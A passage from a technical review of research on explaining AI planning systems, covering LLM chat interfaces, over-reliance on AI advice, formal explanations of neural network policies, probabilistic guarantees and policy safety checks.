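Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen chat questions and found that the LLM had correctly identified the question type and goals in 91. In most errors, the LLM either asked for clarification needlessly or treated a question as a follow-up when it needed a new computation. The researchers did not measure how accurate the summarised answers were, and they turned off the translation of new goals so that all participants had the same task. They also note that domain experts may behave differently from lay people and ask more complex questions.

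### Whether people would notice a wrong answer

A chat that people like may also make them less critical. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice, while the others could also explore explanations in a dashboard or a chat. The researchers measured how often people kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with an LLM chat. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The LLM chat was added later and was not part of the preregistered comparison.

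The study by Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure over-reliance, and the loan results may not apply to planning. In the loan task, people had no sign that the advice was wrong, whereas IPEXCO users can test some answers by enforcing the goals. If a chat answer wrongly describes a set of goals as feasible, the solver will find no plan in the next round. But if an answer wrongly describes a goal as impossible, users may never try it. A study could measure this by inserting a few false claims that a goal is impossible and counting how many users question them.

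Fouilhé and colleagues leave the planning to a solver partly because they think LLMs cannot reliably do complex planning tasks, but this reason is out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports LLMs performing on a par with leading solvers. The company Hiverge also used LLMs to generate planning code that won both large-problem tracks of the Beluga competition, according to the article *Recognizing Excellence in the Beluga™ AI Challenge* (AIoDP, 2026) on Europe's AI-on-Demand Platform.

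Formal methods are still useful because conflicts depend on claims that no plan exists. If an LLM proposes a plan, a simple program can check it by simulating the actions one at a time. But the claim that part 12 can't reach production without a swap is about every possible plan. If an LLM looks for a plan without a swap and finds none, that is the same kind of evidence as a failed run of SSBP. Establishing the claim requires an exhaustive search or a proof that a separate program can check. An LLM could write that proof, and once the proof passed the check, it would be as reliable as one from a conventional solver.

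## Explaining policies that were learned or that face uncertainty

An operator can read a plan from beginning to end, but a policy specifies an action for every state that could arise. Ten parts that can each be in one of six places give about 60 million states. If a neural network computes the policy, even the choice of one action is hard to understand, because it results from thousands of additions and multiplications on numbers with no everyday meaning.

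### The facts behind a decision

*Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, 2023) uses abductive explanations for a policy's decisions. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts about the current state that determines the policy's choice, whatever the other facts are. Let π(*s*) be the action that the policy π picks in state *s*. A set of facts *z* explains the action *a* if π(*s*) = *a* for every state *s* that contains *z*, and *z* is minimal if no proper subset of it also explains *a*.

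Suppose a van and a parcel are at the depot on a dry Friday, and the van's tank is full. The policy works as follows:

- If the van and the parcel are both at the depot, load the parcel.
- If the van is at the depot with the parcel on board, refuel if the tank is low. Otherwise take the bridge in dry weather and the ring road in rain.
- If the van is at the customer's with the parcel on board, unload.
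- If the van is at the customer's without the parcel, drive back.

The policy's first action is to load the parcel, and the explanation is {van at depot, parcel at depot}. When both facts hold, the policy loads the parcel whatever the day, the weather or the amount of fuel. If either fact is missing, it might do something else.

A neural network has no rules to read, so a solver has to find which facts of the state determine the network's action. The program translates the network into constraints and applies the removal procedure for conflicts to the facts of the state. Each time the program removes a fact, the solver searches for a state that matches the remaining facts but makes the network pick a different action. If no such state exists, the program leaves that fact out of the explanation.

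A decision can have several explanations. In an example from Selvey and colleagues, a driver heading for a toll road has both a pass and cash. Either is enough for the policy to send the driver straight to the toll gate, but the method returns only one explanation, so the driver may not learn that the other would also have been enough. The explanation gives the facts that produced the choice, but it isn't contrastive, because it doesn't show how another action would have compared.

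### From one decision to a sequence

Under its policy, the van loads the parcel, takes the bridge and unloads. To explain all three actions, Selvey and colleagues look for a minimal set of facts about the *initial* state that determines the whole sequence. One way is to give the solver a copy of the network for every step, but the problem soon becomes too large.

Their faster method uses the known effects of the actions to work out which facts hold after each step. They prove that a set of initial facts explains the sequence exactly when, at every step, the facts that follow from it explain that step's action. The solver can therefore test one decision at a time:

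| Fact left open | Load | Take the bridge | Unload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | fixed | fixed | fixed | stays out |
| Dry weather | fixed | not fixed | – | goes back |
| Full tank | fixed | not fixed | – | goes back |
| Parcel at depot | not fixed | – | – | goes back |
| Van at depot | not fixed | – | – | goes back |

The explanation of the sequence includes the weather and the tank because they matter for the next action, although they did not matter for loading. It leaves out "parcel on board" because loading makes that fact true, even though the second decision depends on it. With *n* actions and *m* facts, the method needs at most *n* × *m* tests.

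An unexpected fact in a minimal explanation justifies a closer look at the policy. The explanation shows only that the weather matters, not why. The bridge may flood in rain, or the network may have just learned a pattern from its training examples.

The method assumes that every action has known effects that don't depend on the circumstances, and that neither the actions nor the policy involves chance. It also treats every combination of facts as possible, so an explanation may include a fact only to rule out a state that could never occur.

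### Tests on neural networks

Selvey and colleagues tested the method on Action Schema Networks (ASNets), neural networks designed for planning. An ASNet has a small module for each action and each fact, and connects each action to the facts it requires or changes. Modules of the same type share weights, so a network trained on small problems can also handle larger ones of the same kind.

| Problem type | Problems | Policy reached the goal | Explained in time |
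|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking 2 to 10 blocks | 90 | 71% | all of these |
| Carrying 1 to 15 balls between two rooms | 15 | 100% | 93% |
| Sliding three tiles on a 2×2 grid | 11 | 100% | all |
| Parking two cars at 2 to 4 kerbs | 22 | 55% | all of these |

The time limit was four hours for the ball problems and three for the rest. Explanations were always smaller than the full state description, and for most ball problems they contained a quarter of its facts. Some of this reduction is easy to achieve. For instance, the description of the tile puzzle lists which squares are neighbours, which never changes and so never needs explaining.

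The longest ball plan the method explained had 41 actions and required 1,442 solver tests, and one block problem required 2,176. Testing one decision at a time was five to ten times faster than copying the network for every step, and the copying approach failed on problems with more than four balls. The networks had to be unusually sparse, with most of their modules removed, because the solver could not handle standard ASNets. An operator who has to react within minutes could not rely on this method for problems the size of a real site.

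In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan and colleagues (2023) developed formal explanations for networks that act repeatedly. They report that these explanations were more reliable than those from methods without formal guarantees.

Translating the whole network into readable rules would avoid the need to explain each decision separately. CORDIS reports that TUPLES distilled graph neural networks, which represent objects as points and their relations as links, into formulas of a logic called C². According to *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (2026), these formulas can use only two variables but can count. An example is "Rack *x* holds at least three jigs." None of the publications CORDIS lists appears to cover this translation, so it is unclear how closely the formulas match the networks or how long they are.

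### Guarantees under uncertainty

The methods so far assume that actions always have the same effect. When they don't, a policy can avoid a storm on one flight and hit it on the next, so "avoid the storm" is no longer simply true or false of the policy. Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies*, replace such goals with guarantees of two kinds:

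- The policy ends in a state with certain facts with probability at least α.
- The policy's expected cost, such as time or fuel, is at most β.

SSP stands for "stochastic shortest path", the problem of reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost when actions have uncertain outcomes. Formally, a set of guarantees is feasible if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and meets every guarantee. If no policy does, the tool can look for conflicts among the guarantees as it would among goals.

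In their example, an aircraft crosses a small grid to an airport, and each move has a one-in-five chance of drifting one cell to the left. The pilot wants to avoid a thunderstorm and an area of heavy traffic. One policy avoids the storm with probability 0.78, the highest possible, but avoids the traffic with probability only 0.168. Another avoids the storm with probability 0.752 and the traffic with probability 0.36. According to Steinmetz and colleagues, no policy can exceed 0.36 for traffic and still guarantee any chance of avoiding the storm. A pilot who wants a 50% chance of avoiding the storm and a 40% chance of avoiding the traffic therefore has to lower one of these targets.

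Time limits can also conflict with these guarantees. If the expected flight time is limited to five units, no policy avoids the storm with a probability above 0.752. With a limit of three units, no guarantee about the storm is possible.

A user may list several thresholds for the same quantity, such as three, five and eight units of time. Steinmetz and colleagues count a conflict as minimal only if moving to any looser threshold on the list would also resolve it. If a limit of eight units already clashes with the other guarantees, the user sees that conflict without repeats for five and three. This deals with the difficulty the Beluga tool had with limits on swaps.

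Explaining a policy by checking two or more guarantees is harder than finding the policy, unless the complexity classes EXP and NEXP turn out to be equal. Finding a policy is EXP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of their description. Checking a single guarantee is also EXP-complete, because the solver can optimise that quantity and compare the result with the threshold. Checking two or more is NEXP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time but may need far longer to find one. For plans without uncertainty, explaining and planning are in the same complexity class.

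The increase occurs only if the policy is not allowed to choose at random. Tossing a coin between the two flight policies would give 0.766 for the storm and 0.264 for the traffic, and allowing such mixtures keeps the question in EXP. But a pilot is unlikely to accept a route chosen by coin toss.

Steinmetz and colleagues tested their methods on 1,047 generated problems, allowing 30 minutes for each. The best method overall found all the conflicts in 497. A leading solver found the highest probability of reaching the original goals in 921, which shows how much work the explanations add. Allowing random choices raised the number of explained problems only to 609, so most of the difficulty seems to come from having several guarantees at once.

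The test set included 90 Beluga problems in which the order of the factory's requests was uncertain. The guarantees concerned the probability of serving every production line, the number of racks left unused and the expected number of moves between racks. The same method explained 50 of these problems, although they had at most six incoming parts and three racks.

Another method first computes every combination of values for which no policy can improve one value without worsening another. Answering each question then takes a fraction of a second, which would suit an operator with many questions. On the Beluga problems that both methods solved, however, this method averaged 773 seconds of computing time, compared with 42 for testing the guarantees directly.

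Airbus's flight-diversion demonstrator is the most natural use for this kind of explanation. In a talk before the project began, Airbus researcher Teichteil (2022) showed what a pilot might see: a warning that the planned route will hit a thunderstorm with probability 0.95, and an option to avoid it and land five minutes later. According to CORDIS, the finished demonstrator combines A*, a standard route-search algorithm, with reinforcement learning, which learns a policy by trial and error. It explains conflicts between fuel, time, cost and safety. CORDIS doesn't give a sample explanation or specify whether the explanations use probabilities, and no test with pilots appears to have been published.

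### Using a policy to find conflicts on larger problems

A learned policy can also help explain ordinary plans. An exhaustive search for conflicts is feasible only on small problems, so Eifler, Fišer and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*, search only among plans that stay close to what a trained ASNet would do. One way to measure closeness is to count the actions that differ from the network's first choice. Another is to find the largest gap, at any step of the plan, between the probability the network assigns to its first choice and the probability it assigns to the action taken.

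The answer to "why not *p*?" is therefore that the user has to give up another goal or depart further from the policy to achieve *p*. The user can widen the search to see whether the conflict disappears.

Like the Beluga tool's fast solver, the restricted search can make goals look incompatible when they are not, but never the reverse. A correction computed this way therefore always works, but may drop more goals than necessary.

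Every real conflict contains a reported one. Eifler and colleagues state that every reported conflict is also part of a real one, but this is not true in general. On the parent's busy afternoon, where only dinner and the match clash, the method would report {shopping} as a conflict by itself if no plan close to the policy included shopping. The parent might then give up the shopping for no reason.

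The tests covered 12 types of problem, including Beluga. When plans could depart from the policy in up to three actions, the policy-guided search finished at least as many problems of every type as the exact computation did. To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the policy-guided search with an exhaustive search that stopped after 30 minutes. They counted the share of all goal combinations that each method had shown to be feasible by then.

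On problems small enough for the exact computation, the interrupted search approached the right answer faster on 9 of the 12 types. On larger problems, the policy helped only when the budget for actions was fairly large. With such a budget, counting departures from the policy more than doubled the number of combinations shown to be feasible on four types. For three of those four, about a third of the test problems were also used to train the network, which may make the method look better than it is. The comparison on large problems does not include Beluga, so it provides no evidence of a gain at the scale Airbus needs.

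CORDIS also lists *Action Policy Explanations in Oversubscription Planning*, a 2023 workshop paper by Siji and the same three colleagues. Its title refers to explaining the policy itself, and the 2024 paper leaves that use of these approximate conflicts to future work. Conflicts within a small distance of the policy would show which goals the policy gives up and how far it would have to change to achieve them.

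### Correct reasons for bad actions

An abductive explanation can be correct even when the action is bad. If a driver has no cash or pass, the toll-road policy in Selvey and colleagues sends them to a cash machine and then, if it is raining, has them buy a pass online, which they could have done at home. The method would list the rain among the reasons for this sequence but would not show that the trip was useless. Similarly, the explanation for taking the bridge would be the same if the bridge were too weak to carry the van.

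A policy is safe if it can never reach an unsafe state from any permitted starting point. Vinzent and colleagues (2023) work on checking this for neural networks by merging many states into a few groups. If no path through the groups leads to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. If a path does, it may be a false alarm caused by the merging, and the program has to divide the groups more finely. According to CORDIS, TUPLES also repaired unsafe Beluga policies based on decision trees until it could prove them safe. A policy that never moves anything might also pass such a proof, and the proof doesn't explain to an operator why a policy moved a particular jig.

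The two kinds of analysis overlap. When a sequence reaches the goal, its abductive explanation also proves that the policy will reach the goal by the same actions from every other state that shares the facts in the explanation. This guarantees success in part of the state space, but it does not rule out harm along the way.

None of the experiments on these methods involved operators. Eifler and colleagues mention a user survey in which conflict explanations proved useful for Beluga planning, but the survey did not test their approximation. CORDIS lists a report and software on explaining learned policies, scheduled for the project's thirtieth month. No later study seems to have tested such explanations with their intended users.
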